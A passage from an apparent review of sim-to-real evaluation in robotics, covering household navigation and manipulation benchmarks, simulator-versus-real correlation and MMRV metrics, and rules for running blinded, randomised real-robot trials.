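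These results don't show that simulated data is better in general. Fifty or 100 real demonstrations cover few situations, and the same number collected in many different homes might have narrowed the difference. Training on simulated data alone also doesn't always work so well. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), a policy trained on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task averaged only 35% on a real arm. It still beat policies trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations, though those policies used a different design. When a few real demonstrations can be collected, combining them with simulated data is often better, and *HyperSim* reports gains from doing so.

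### Finding objects in real homes

A well-known warning about simulated scores comes from navigation. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) tested three policies on a wheeled robot that had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed in six homes that were new to it. Each policy had 60 trials, and the testing took about 45 hours in total.

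The end-to-end policy used a single neural network to turn camera images and other sensor data into movements. The modular policy first built a map labelled with the objects it had seen, then used a learned component to choose where to search and ordinary planning software to get there. The classical policy built the same kind of map but explored the nearest unknown area.

| Policy | Simulation | Real homes |
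|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The fall from 77% to 23% is widely quoted, but the two figures come from different versions of the end-to-end policy. Gervet and colleagues trained four versions and tried each ten times in one real home:

| End-to-end version | Simulated benchmark | One real home |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the benchmark's camera settings, object recognition trained on simulated images | 77% | 0 of 10 |
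| 2: as version 1, but with the real robot's camera settings | 71% | 0 of 10 |
| 3: as version 2, but with object recognition trained on real images | 61% | 1 of 10 |
| 4: as version 3, but without the final stage of trial-and-error training | 48% | 3 of 10 |

The researchers chose version 4 for the six homes, so the fair comparison is between its success rates of 48% in simulation and 23% in the homes. Part of that drop may be due to the limit of 200 steps in the real trials, compared with 500 in the simulated benchmark. Version 1 had a larger drop, from eight successes in ten trials in a 3D scan of the test home to none in ten in the home itself.

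Each change that lowered the simulated score left the real score the same or raised it, as one would expect if the policies had learned to exploit the simulator. But the differences between the real scores are small enough to be due to chance, so the exact order of the four versions is uncertain.

Differences between simulated and real images were a major cause of the failures. When Gervet and colleagues moved an object-recognition model from simulated images to real ones, its accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.10 on a standard scale from 0 to 1. The end-to-end policy chose every movement based on such images, and its mistakes accumulated. The modular policy's search component received only the labelled map, in which a simulated couch and a real couch look the same.

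The researchers tried adding noise to the simulator with a ready-made model of depth-camera noise, but it made real performance worse, probably because the model didn't match their camera. Randomisation has to cover the errors that occur on the real robot, and other kinds of noise can just make training harder.

The modular policy also failed for different reasons in simulation and in real homes. In real homes, five of its six failures came from the depth sensor. For example, a reflection in a mirror added a second bed to the map, and noise made an open doorway look closed. The simulated benchmark assumed perfect depth, so it contained neither problem. Most of the simulated failures came from poor scans of objects or floors, which don't occur in a real home. A developer who used the simulator to decide what to fix would have worked on the wrong problems.

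Later work supports the modular approach but also shows that an end-to-end policy can transfer. *Realistic Mobile Manipulation Tasks for Evaluating Home-Assistant Robots* (Yenamandra, 2023) reports that a modular system called GOAT reached 83% of 675 goals in nine real homes. In *PoliFormer*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used trial and error in as many as 150,000 simulated houses to train an end-to-end policy that relied on an ordinary colour camera. They then ran it on two types of real robot without further training. It beat earlier methods by 13.3 percentage points on one and 33.3 on the other.

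An important difference is that Zeng and colleagues started with a general vision model and kept it fixed while training the rest of the policy. The policy could therefore learn to search houses without learning vision from simulated images. *MolmoB0T* used the same precaution. This makes the 2022 results good evidence against learning vision from unrealistic images, but weaker evidence against end-to-end policies in general.

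To save time, Zeng and colleagues also made their simulator less realistic. After a collision check, the robot usually jumped to its next position instead of rolling there. The policy still transferred, presumably because finding an object depends much more on what the robot sees than on how its wheels turn.

### The HomeRobot challenge

*HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) added object handling to the search. A robot has to find a named object in an unfamiliar home, pick it up and put it on a named piece of furniture. Researchers can run the same software in a simulator and on a real robot called Stretch.

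The two basic systems that came with the benchmark did better in reality than in simulation. With a standard object detector, success rates in simulation were all below 1%. In a real three-room apartment, the system based on hand-written rules succeeded in 3 of 20 trials, and the one that used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) succeeded in 4. The robots found the object in 70% of real trials but in fewer than 30% of simulated ones. The apartment may have been easier to search, and the detector, like the one Gervet and colleagues used, may have worked better on real images.

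*Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that followed in 2023. The organisers ran 250 simulated trials for each entry, then tested the top three teams' software in a real apartment for three trials each.

| System | Simulation | Real apartment |
|---|---|---|
| UniTeam, the winner | 10.8% | 1 of 3 |
| Rulai | 3.2% | 0 of 3 |
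| KuzHum | 2.4% | 0 of 3 |
| Rule-based baseline | 0.8% | 1 of 3 |
| Reinforcement-learning baseline | 0.0% | 2 of 3 |

The organisers took UniTeam's success as a sign that simulation had predicted the real results. The table supports neither this conclusion nor its opposite. The system that never succeeded in simulation did best in the apartment, but three trials are too few to rank systems whose success rates might be anywhere from a few per cent to well over half. The competition was more clearly a practical success, because UniTeam wrote software in simulation that completed the whole task on a real Stretch robot, even though none of the top three teams had one.

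### Why walking and drone racing transferred well

Simulation has worked much better for some kinds of movement. Aljalbout and colleagues credit it with four-legged robots that walk reliably over difficult terrain, later two-legged ones, and drones that beat human champions in races. These tasks are also hard, so difficulty alone can't explain why home navigation transferred less well to real robots.

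A more likely explanation is that the important differences were easier to describe. Many walking policies rely mainly on joint angles, body tilt and similar measurements, which a simulator can calculate without rendering realistic images. The robot's body also stays nearly the same from one place to the next. Its mass, motor strength and delays may be uncertain, but engineers can measure them roughly and randomise them around those values in simulation. If a foot slips, new sensor readings arrive within milliseconds and the policy can adjust the next movement.

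Racing drones add cameras and fast aerodynamics, but a race still involves one well-understood machine and a limited set of things to recognise. Developers of flying and walking robots often reduce camera images to simpler information before the policy uses them, much as the modular navigator did. Developers of racing drones also combined measurements of the real vehicle with domain randomisation. Developers also commonly penalise abrupt commands during training, because real motors follow smooth ones more accurately.

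A robot working in a kitchen has far fewer of these advantages. It meets new objects, shiny surfaces and unfamiliar layouts, and a small error in the simulated friction can make it drop a glass and fail the task. The success of walking policies is therefore good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can control a real robot's own body, but weaker evidence that it can handle objects.

### Whether real-robot success should be a separate milestone

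Even a very large simulated test contains only the effects that its makers included. *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes a simulation-trained robot that reached its goal in 60% of indoor and 40% of outdoor trials, with ten trials in all. It failed mainly by hitting obstacles unlike those in its training, such as a small square kerb. A kerb is easy to simulate, but running more simulated trials would not have revealed the problem unless somebody had thought to include one.

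Running more simulated trials reduces random error but not the error caused by the simulator itself. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated trials. The 95% margin of error is about ±3 percentage points, but if the simulator makes the task 20 points too easy, the real robot's success rate is around 50%. Twenty real trials would have a margin of about ±22 points, but their average would be centred on the robot's true success rate in the location tested. A large number of simulated trials therefore can't replace all of the real ones.

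Real trials are also much harder to reset than simulated ones. A simulator can set the starting conditions exactly, even placing an object in mid-air at a chosen speed. In a laboratory, by the time someone has put a mug back, the motors may be warmer and the battery lower. Real tests are therefore slower and less repeatable, but they also expose the policy to changes that will occur in use. Their slowness also helps, because developers can't easily try thousands of versions on the real test and keep the one that happened to score best.

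Anyone deciding whether to let a robot work near people needs evidence about the physical machine. Physical trials can't prove that the robot will never hit someone or damage a floor with a leak, but they can reveal failures of the motors, sensors and emergency stop that the simulator may not model.

One objection is that a "real" test could involve anything from a block on a tidy bench to six private homes or a busy street. The HomeRobot finalists only had to move a cup, a toy animal and a toy lemon in one apartment. Testing on a real robot is just one of four kinds of realism in Yenamandra's thesis, and a robot can meet that condition without meeting the other three, which are working without detailed instructions, handling unfamiliar objects and operating for long periods.

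This is a good reason to state the conditions in the milestone. "Placed rigid objects in 79% of trials across four real settings" is a much more useful claim than "works in the real world". Stating them also keeps readers from taking success on a laboratory bench as evidence that a robot would work on a street.

A varied simulator can also be harder than a fixed laboratory. *MolmoB0T*'s main policy averaged 64.1% across the simulated tabletop tests, which used many unfamiliar objects and houses, but 79.2% in the real trials. π0.5, which had trained on real images, averaged 10.0% in the simulated tests and 39.2% in the real ones. Realistic scenery can also make simulated tests harder. Kim, Min and colleagues found in *ReALFRED* that existing household agents did worse in scanned homes than in the artist-made rooms of an earlier benchmark.

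A low simulated score can also reflect faults in the test. Of the 1,093 simulated trials of the modular navigator, 157 ended with the robot at the right kind of object but were first counted as failures because nobody had labelled that object. Gervet and colleagues corrected for this by hand, which raised the success rate from 67% to 81%. When simulated and real layouts match, the real test may well be harder. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), five policies attempted the same 45 layouts in a simulator and on a real arm. All five did worse on the arm, but their ranking stayed the same.

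The objection shows that a real result isn't always more impressive than a simulated one. Real-world success still needs a separate milestone, because variety in a simulator can't make up for missing physics. HomeRobot's simulator has dozens of furnished homes but doesn't model the contact between the gripper and the object, so success in all of them wouldn't be evidence that a robot can pick up a real cup.

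## Measuring how well simulation predicts real performance

All five policies in SO-101 Bench did worse on a real arm than in the simulator, but they ranked in the same order. A team could therefore have used the simulator to choose which policy to develop further, but not to decide whether one was good enough to sell. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, treats a simulated score as a measure of real performance only if it agrees with real trials. Researchers check this agreement by running the same test on the same policies in simulation and on real robots.

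### The paired design

In a paired test, each policy attempts matching tasks in simulation and in the real world, and receives one score for each setting. The starting positions, instructions, end conditions and time limits should be identical, so that a difference between the two scores comes from the simulator and not from a different mix of conditions.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) ran an influential early test of this kind in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 metre lab and scanned each layout with a 3D camera in about ten minutes. Nine navigation models, all trained in simulation, then steered a wheeled robot along the same five routes, and each model ran each route three times in every layout. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the 405 simulated runs took less than a minute.

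The simulator used the settings of a public 2019 competition. Nearly all the models reached their goals almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. This was partly because a simulated robot slid along any wall it hit. The models had learned to use this as a shortcut, but the real robot stopped on contact.

### Correlation and rank violation

Kadian and colleagues summarised the two sets of scores with the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation, where $S_i$ is the simulated score of policy $i$, $R_i$ its real score, and a bar marks an average:

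$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}} .$$

An $r$ of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means simulated scores have little or no linear relationship with real ones. In the competition's simulator, $r$ for success rates was 0.18. Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised $r$ to 0.844.

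Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* that Pearson's correlation has two weaknesses as a test of a simulator. It is lower when the relationship between simulated and real success rates is curved, even if the simulator ranks every policy correctly. It also varies widely when the policies have similar real success rates, because small chance differences then determine the result. Spearman's correlation solves the first problem by using only the ranks, but it penalizes swapping two nearly equal policies as much as swapping a good one and a bad one.

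Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each pair of policies, let

$$V_{ij} = \begin{cases} |R_i - R_j| & \text{if the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each policy contributes its largest violation, and the measure is the average over all $N$ policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} V_{ij} .$$

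Zero is a perfect score. Many later projects report both measures, including *SimFoundry* (2026), which generates simulated scenes automatically. The table gives a worked example with four policies.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Simulator's error | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | +20 points | 0 |
| B | 50% | 70% | +20 points | 0.10 |
| C | 60% | 65% | +5 points | 0.10 |
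| D | 80% | 90% | +10 points | 0 |

The correlation is about 0.96. The simulator misorders only B and C, whose real success rates differ by 0.10, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 4 = 0.05. The simulator does well on both measures, but it overstates success by about 14 percentage points on average. It could therefore mislead a buyer who requires a success rate of at least 65%, because three of the policies meet that requirement in simulation but only D meets it in reality.

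### Matching a simulator to a real scene

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for two common robot arms, on the principle that a simulator only has to be realistic enough to predict performance. They placed the simulated arm and objects in front of a photograph of the real background, copied real textures onto the objects, and adjusted the arm's colours. They also replayed recorded commands and tuned the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated gripper followed the recorded path.

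Matching only some parts of the simulated image to the real scene could make the simulation a worse predictor. In tests of three policies on opening and closing drawers, the MMRV was 0.087 without any visual matching. It rose to 0.142 with a photographed background and a realistic drawer but an unmatched arm, and fell to 0.050 when all three matched. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistent parts of an image confuse a policy more than an image that is artificial throughout.

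Newer methods automate much of this work. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSNAP*, build a scene from a single photograph:

1. A vision-language model names the objects, and a second model outlines them.
2. Other models estimate each object's shape, size and position in three dimensions.
3. An optimiser separates objects that overlap and lowers objects that float, alternating with periods in which everything settles under simulated gravity.
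4. An image generator fills in the background hidden by the objects, and another model turns it into a backdrop that the robot can see but not touch.

The third step matters because the first estimates are often physically impossible. The researchers measured a collision rate between objects of 0.36 with gravity alone and 0.03 with the full procedure.

Zhang and colleagues checked the geometry by replaying recorded robot movements in five reconstructed scenes. The simulated robot grasped and moved the right object in all five, compared with two for a rival method. But a photograph doesn't show how heavy or slippery an object is, so a vision-language model guesses the mass and friction. The method also leaves out cloth, grains and liquids.

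A company with access to the robot can collect more than a photograph. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes the technology of SceniX, a simulation company that joined World Labs in July 2026. SceniX records the robot, its sensors, the objects and demonstrations of the task, then reconstructs them as an interactive scene. In one check, a real and a simulated robot carried out the same commands for packing a box, without correcting their movements, and the motion of the objects closely matched. World Labs says that simulated tests predict which policies will do better and where they will fail. Because the company is describing its own product, independent paired tests would make the claim more convincing.

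### Learned video models as test environments

A learned video model, also called a world model, takes the current camera image and a planned movement and predicts the images the robot would see next, without needing explicit shapes or friction values. The policy chooses its next movement from the predicted images, the model predicts the result, and the cycle repeats until the trial ends.

WALL-SS is a model of this kind from the Chinese company X Square Robot. According to 爱范儿's *机器人运动会散场后，自变量给机器人建了一座虚拟训练场* (2026), it can simulate 60 seconds of pouring water or tidying objects. The company ran several policies in both the model and the real world, and those that did well in the model often did well on the robot.

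Such models tend to predict success too often, because most recorded demonstrations are successes. If the object nearly always rises after the gripper closes in these recordings, the model may learn to show it rising even when the fingers have missed. Errors can also build up over a long trial, so that objects drift out of place.

A simple calculation shows how optimism affects the two measures. Suppose a model turns a share $h$ of all failures into successes. A policy with a real success rate $R$ then scores

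$$S = R + h(1-R) .$$

If the model predicts success for half of real failures ($h = 0.5$), policies that really succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time score 60%, 75% and 90%. The correlation is exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0, although the worst policy appears to succeed more often than it fails. The differences between policies have also halved, so telling them apart would take roughly four times as many trials. Testers can check for this fault directly by giving the model the starting images and commands from real failures and counting how many it predicts as successes.

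### Recent validation results

In the main SIMPLER test, six policies attempted three kinds of task on a simulated and a real Google robot. The correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.924, and the MMRV averaged 0.056. Li and colleagues also tried a much simpler way to rank the policies, by measuring how closely their outputs matched recorded demonstrations. The correlation with real performance was then only 0.308, so running the policies in a simulator predicted real performance much better.

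Several projects in 2026 reported similar figures. *H2RBench* (2026) compares methods for teaching robots from recordings of people. *WorldComposer* (2026) tests four policies on three tasks in scenes that resemble real ones without copying them exactly. It runs these tests at several levels of difference from the training conditions. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated scores with results from RoboArena, a shared programme of real-robot tests. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) uses versions of π0.5, trained on real data for each task, to control several robots.

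X Square Robot released another simulated benchmark, X2Real, in October 2026. 高 (2026), in *自变量发布 X2Real 仿真评测基准*, reports correlations of 0.96 for success rates and 0.99 for progress scores, which give partial credit. *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) shows that those figures come from one policy on five of the easier tasks. Adding three precision tasks lowers the correlations to 0.74 and 0.84.

| Test | What the points represent | Correlation |
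|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 6 policies, averaged over 3 kinds of task | 0.92 |
| *H2RBench*, robot demonstrations only | Teaching methods | 0.97 |
| *H2RBench*, with the most human demonstrations | Teaching methods | 0.89 |
| *WorldComposer* | 4 policies on 3 tasks, at several levels | 0.91 |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Policies, compared with 752 real picking tasks | 0.96 |
| *Genie Sim Benchmark* | 22 combinations of robot and task | 0.97 |
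| Zhang and colleagues | 10 tasks | 0.89 |
| *X2Real Technical Report*, easier tasks | 5 tasks, one policy | 0.96 |
| *X2Real Technical Report*, all tasks | 8 tasks, one policy | 0.74 |

The last four rows measure something different from the others. A correlation across tasks shows how well a simulator separates easy tasks from hard ones, but not whether it ranks the better policy higher. Suppose policy A succeeds in 90%, 60% and 30% of real trials on three tasks, and policy B in 80%, 50% and 20%. If the simulator gives A's scores to B and B's to A, the correlation across tasks is 1 for each policy, even though the simulator ranks the worse policy higher on every task.

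Knowing which tasks are hard is useful, especially if the simulated and real scores are close. *Genie Sim Benchmark* reports an average absolute error of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is stronger evidence about readiness than a correlation alone. For 14 of its 22 combinations, the agreement was already strong before the researchers calibrated the simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues had larger errors on some tasks, including one where the policy succeeded in 73.3% of simulated trials but only 50.0% of real ones.

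The number of points also matters. For $n$ independent points, an approximate 95% range for the true correlation is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh} r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right),$$

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent and artanh its inverse. For a correlation of 0.96 over five tasks, the range is about 0.51 to 1.00. For 0.74 over eight tasks, it is 0.07 to 0.95, and for 0.97 over 22 combinations, 0.92 to 0.99. The X2Real results therefore can't establish whether its simulator is excellent or mediocre, even before considering how the company chose the tasks.

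### Similar scores from different behaviour

The individual X2Real trials explain much of the difference between five tasks and eight. When the task was to put a spoon in a bowl, the policy had similar success rates in real trials (100%) and simulated ones (80%), but the robot behaved differently. The real robot usually picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated robot made repeated attempts in nearly every trial, including ten in the trial that the report describes.

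Retrying didn't help when the first mistake changed the scene. The policy placed a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real trials but never in simulation. After a failed placement, the legs of the simulated glasses could fold, a situation the policy hadn't trained for.

*RoboColiseum* (2026), the technical paper on the benchmark of the same name, likewise warns that strong feedback can mask a mismatch between the simulated robot and the real one. A policy that keeps looking and correcting may reach the mug even if the simulated motors respond wrongly. Success rates in simulation and reality then agree despite the wrong physics, and the mismatch appears only in tasks that leave no room for correction. A tighter time limit would probably have exposed the problem with the spoon, because ten attempts take much longer than one.

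### Weak policies and close contests

Adding one useless policy can turn a poor correlation into an excellent one. Suppose three policies succeed 60%, 65% and 70% of the time in reality and score 70%, 60% and 65% in simulation. The correlation is −0.5, so the simulator is a worse guide than chance. If we add a fourth policy that always fails in both places, the correlation rises to 0.98. The MMRV also improves, falling from 0.083 to 0.063, because the fourth policy adds a zero to the average.

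This can happen in real validation studies. One of the six policies in the main SIMPLER test came from the very beginning of its training, and any reasonable simulator should rank it near the bottom.

Suppose the real success rates of a group of policies have a standard deviation of $\sigma_R$, and the simulator adds independent errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma_\varepsilon$. The expected correlation is roughly

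$$r \approx \frac{\sigma_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}} .$$

If a simulator's errors are 5 points, its correlation with real performance is about 0.97 when the policies' real success rates vary by 20 points, and 0.51 when they vary by 3. The same simulator will therefore have a lower correlation as the field matures and the leading policies become more alike, even if nobody changes it or exploits its flaws.

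Weak policies can reasonably be included in these tests because developers often need to compare early and late versions of a policy, or to find out whether a change has broken something, and in those cases the differences are large. For choosing among leading policies, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends measures based on rank, including MMRV, because correlation is unstable when real success rates are close. Researchers could also report the correlation with the weakest policies removed. If it falls sharply, the simulator is useful for identifying failures but not for choosing between good policies.

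### New policies and altered conditions

How well a simulator predicts real performance depends on the policies used to validate it. In *H2RBench*, the MMRV for the same benchmark rose from 0.014 to 0.060, both good values, when the methods also trained on as many human demonstrations as possible.

X2Real involves a larger change of this kind. The policy in its paired test had trained only on real data, but the benchmark ranks policies after further training on simulated demonstrations, which can teach them how objects behave in that particular simulator. Several of those policies did comparatively well at placing the glasses on the shelf, the task the real-data policy always failed. The correlation of 0.74 or 0.84 may not apply to policies with this further training. X Square Robot could check by running them on real robots.

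Training data can also affect the direction of the error. The navigation models in the 2019 experiment had trained in simulation and exploited it, so their simulated scores were too high. A policy trained on real images may instead score too low in simulation, because simulated images differ from its training data. A simulator-based leaderboard that includes both kinds of policy could therefore favor those trained in simulation, even if it ranks the policies within each kind correctly.

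Simulation that predicts performance well in one room may not do so in others either. Kadian and colleagues also scored their nine models on efficiency, which combines success with path length, and published the scores for scanned homes as well as for the lab. The table gives correlations with the real lab results, with the figures for homes calculated from those published scores.

| Simulated setting | Sliding on | Sliding off |
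|---|---|---|
| Scan of the same lab | 0.60 | 0.875 |
| Scans of other buildings, mostly more cluttered | 0.74 | 0.24 |

With sliding turned off, results in the scanned lab predicted performance in the real lab better, but results in the other scanned buildings predicted it worse. This may not be a flaw in the simulator, because models that had relied on sliding did badly without it in cluttered buildings but did well in the lab, which had enough open space. Both figures for the other buildings are also uncertain because they are based on nine models. Still, a developer who had validated the simulator in the lab and then tested new policies only in scanned homes could have chosen the wrong policy.

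A later comparison of vision models for robots, *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), found an even larger effect. Real performance had a correlation of −0.475 with an existing simulated benchmark and 0.895 with simulations built to match the real tasks. Close matching isn't always necessary, since *MolmoSpaces* reached a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects using real results that others had collected. Picking up objects may be similar enough everywhere for this to work. *MolmoSpaces* had fewer real trials for opening and closing things, and its estimates for those tasks were less certain.

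The best way to find out whether simulation predicts performance under altered conditions is to test those conditions too. Li and colleagues changed the lighting, background, table, camera position and surrounding objects, one at a time, for two policies. With unfamiliar plain tables, success fell by an average of 4% on the real robot and 2% in simulation. With patterned tables, it fell by 25% on the real robot and 24% in simulation.

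They also used the simulator to predict how changing the real arm's appearance would affect two policies. In simulation, Octo-Base seemed unusually sensitive to the arm's appearance, succeeding in none of the trials with one colouring and 29.3% with another. RT-1-X, trained on the same collection of data, was less sensitive. When the researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's. This is better evidence than a high correlation on familiar conditions, because nobody could have tuned the simulator to match a result that didn't exist yet.

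### Tuning to the simulator

Tuning a simulator to real results can be helpful, but it makes the reported correlation too optimistic if the same results are used for both tuning and testing. Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine models on which they reported a correlation of 0.844, up from 0.18. Some of the increase could therefore be luck, but most of it probably isn't, because real robots don't slide through corners, and the adjusted simulator also identified the model that did best on the real robot.

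The usual remedy is to hold out some data. X2Real divided recorded arm movements into one set for tuning the simulated joints, one for choosing between versions and one for the final check. The same approach would work for policies. A team could tune its simulator using six policies and report the correlation for four others.

Tuning policies to the simulator is harder to prevent. Once publication or funding depends on a simulated score, developers may select policies that exploit the simulator's errors, as training also can. X2Real keeps its training scenes separate from its test scenes and can generate new combinations of objects, layouts and instructions, which stops a policy from succeeding by memorising the test. The separation matters, as the best policy's success rate fell from 53.9% in conditions like those in training to 34.3% in new ones.

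New scenes don't remove errors in the physics, however, because every scene uses the same simulator. Organisers can repeat the paired test each year with the leading policies to detect any that exploit those errors. If simulated scores keep rising while real scores stay level, the simulated benchmark has stopped measuring progress in real performance.

### From a simulated score to a judgement of readiness

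A buyer wants to know how often a robot will succeed, which neither correlation nor MMRV can say. One answer is to correct the simulator's bias. For the four policies in the worked example, the best-fitting line is

$$R \approx 1.17\,S - 0.25 .$$

For a new policy that scores 75% in simulation, the fitted line predicts a real success rate of about 63%. But because the line is fitted to only four policies, the 95% range for that prediction runs from about 23% to 100%. The correction removes most of the average bias but leaves far too much uncertainty for safety or purchasing decisions.

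Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, a proposal from Nvidia published in August 2025, set out three kinds of measure without yet testing them. One compares success rates, using the squared difference for a single task or MMRV for several. Another compares the paths that the robot and objects take, which would have revealed the repeated attempts at picking up the spoon. The third estimates the probability that real success exceeds a chosen threshold $\theta$, given the simulated score:

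$$p(R > \theta \mid S) = \frac{p(S \mid R > \theta)\,p(R > \theta)}{p(S)} .$$

The third comes closest to what a buyer needs. Suppose 30% of a company's past policies proved ready for use, meaning that they succeeded in more than 80% of real trials. Of those, 90% had passed a simulated test, but so had 40% of the policies that weren't ready. The chance that a newly passing policy is ready is then

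$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7} \approx 49\% .$$

Passing the test raises the chance that the policy is ready from 30% to 49%, which is enough to justify trying it on a robot but not selling it. If a better simulator passed only 10% of the unready policies, the chance would be 79%. All of these percentages depend on how earlier policies performed on real robots, so the company can't learn them from the simulator alone.

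## Running and scoring trials on real robots

Developers check simulators against trials on real robots, so a mistake in the real trials also makes that check unreliable. A worn gripper or an observer who hopes the robot will succeed can shift a success rate by more than the difference between two good policies. Testers can prevent many such errors by setting rules before the first trial.

### Order, blinding, resets and records

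Suppose the rubber pads on a gripper wear down during a day of testing, so that any policy's success rate falls steadily from 80% to 60%. If policy A runs all morning and policy B all afternoon, A averages 75% and B 65%, although the two are equally good. Testers can avoid this by running trials in pairs, one for each policy, and choosing at random which policy goes first in each pair, so that wear affects both about equally.

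The person who resets the scene and judges the result shouldn't know which policy is running. Someone who expects the new policy to win may place the mug closer to the gripper, or count the trial as a success when the mug lands half off the rack. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of real-robot test sites where evaluators know the two policies in each comparison only as A and B. An experienced operator might still recognise a language model by its long pauses between movements. In that case, a second person could judge the outcome from a photograph of the final scene.

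In these comparisons, the two policies run one after the other on the same robot, with the same objects, instruction, starting arrangement and time limit, so both face the same difficulty. For a separate set of 20 standard tasks, Nguyen and colleagues wrote cards that give the objects, set-up, time limit and end condition. The card for opening a drawer, for example, requires the robot to pull the drawer at least 70% of the way out and the drawer to stay there for at least a second. Some cards are looser about the starting position, such as the one for standing up a fallen bottle, which only requires the bottle to lie within reach. Some policies may therefore have had easier starting positions than others.

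The rules also have to cover faults and human help. Suppose a robot succeeds in 12 of 20 trials, and a loose camera cable causes four of the failures. Its success rate is 60% over all the trials, which describes the whole machine, or 75% without those four, which describes the policy. Either can be reasonable, but testers should choose before they see the results. They should also decide in advance whether a trial can count as a success if someone pushes the mug back into reach.

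Nguyen and colleagues let operators stop any trial that might damage the robot or the objects, and scored it zero whatever the robot had already achieved. They also ended two series of trials early for safety, one after the policy LingBot-VLA v2 had tried once to put a cup in a drawer, and the other after GR00T N1.7 had tried nine times to take a bowl out of a microwave. They counted the trials they hadn't run as failures. This rule is sensible for anyone who wants a safe robot, but it means that LingBot's 0% on the drawer task comes from a single attempt.

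Publishing every trial protects against selective reporting. Suppose a team trains five versions of a policy, each with a true success rate of 60%, and gives each version ten trials. The best of the five will score about 77% on average, and a reader who sees only that score can't tell that it was partly luck. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the organisations behind RoboColosseum plan to publish all their trials, including the failures. Developers could also train on recordings of slips and dropped objects, which carefully selected demonstrations often leave out.

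### Toyota's comparison of training methods

Toyota Research Institute followed most of these rules when it tested whether training on many tasks makes a robot better at each one. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), the institute trained general models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, drawn from public data and more than 500 of its own tasks, and compared them with policies trained from scratch on a single task.

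The comparison took 1,800 real trials and about 47,000 simulated ones. The team ran the real trials blind and in random order, with 50 for each policy on each task in each condition. They made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, because a test can't separate two policies that both almost always succeed or almost always fail.

On tasks from the original training data, the general models won overall after further training on the task in question. They did so in simulation and on real robots, under both nominal and altered conditions. The results for individual tasks were less decisive:

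| Condition | Real tasks with a clear advantage | Simulated tasks with a clear advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 2 of 3 | 3 of 16 |
| Altered | 2 of 5 | 10 of 16 |

The rise from 3 to 10 simulated tasks supports the team's conclusion that broad training helps most when conditions change. There are too few real tasks to show such a pattern. A test with 50 trials per policy can also miss a large difference. When success rates are near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two policies is 10 percentage points, so the true difference must be about 28 points for a standard test to detect it 80% of the time. With 200 trials per policy, the usual number in the team's simulations, about 14 points would be enough.

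In the Toyota team's trials, all the policies turned a mug the right way up more often on the real robot than in simulation, a surprising result caused by the rule for ending a trial. The simulator stopped each trial at a fixed time, even if the robot had almost finished, while a human operator decided when to stop each real trial. When the team cut off the real recordings at the simulator's time limit, the real success rate fell to a level similar to the simulated one.

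The results apply to particular trained copies of each policy. Training the same policy again with a different random seed might have produced a better or worse copy, and extra trials of the old copy can't measure that difference. After the trials, the team also discovered an error in how it had scaled the training data. The error may have harmed the general models that had no further training on a task. These models did worse than the single-task policies in three of eight comparisons on real robots.

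### Partial credit

The Toyota team also recorded how many stages of a task each robot completed, because a robot that almost finishes is different from one that never moves. Nguyen and colleagues did the same. If a task has $K$ criteria and the robot meets $s_n$ of them in trial $n$, its progress score over $N$ trials is

$$PS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{s_n}{K} .$$

Closing a laptop has four criteria: moving the lid, getting it at least halfway down, nearly closing it and closing it completely. MolmoAct2 closed the lid in 7 of 25 trials, nearly closed it in 17 and only started to move it in one. Its progress score was therefore

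$$\frac{7 \times 4 + 17 \times 3 + 1 \times 1}{25 \times 4} = 80\%,$$

although its success rate was 28%.

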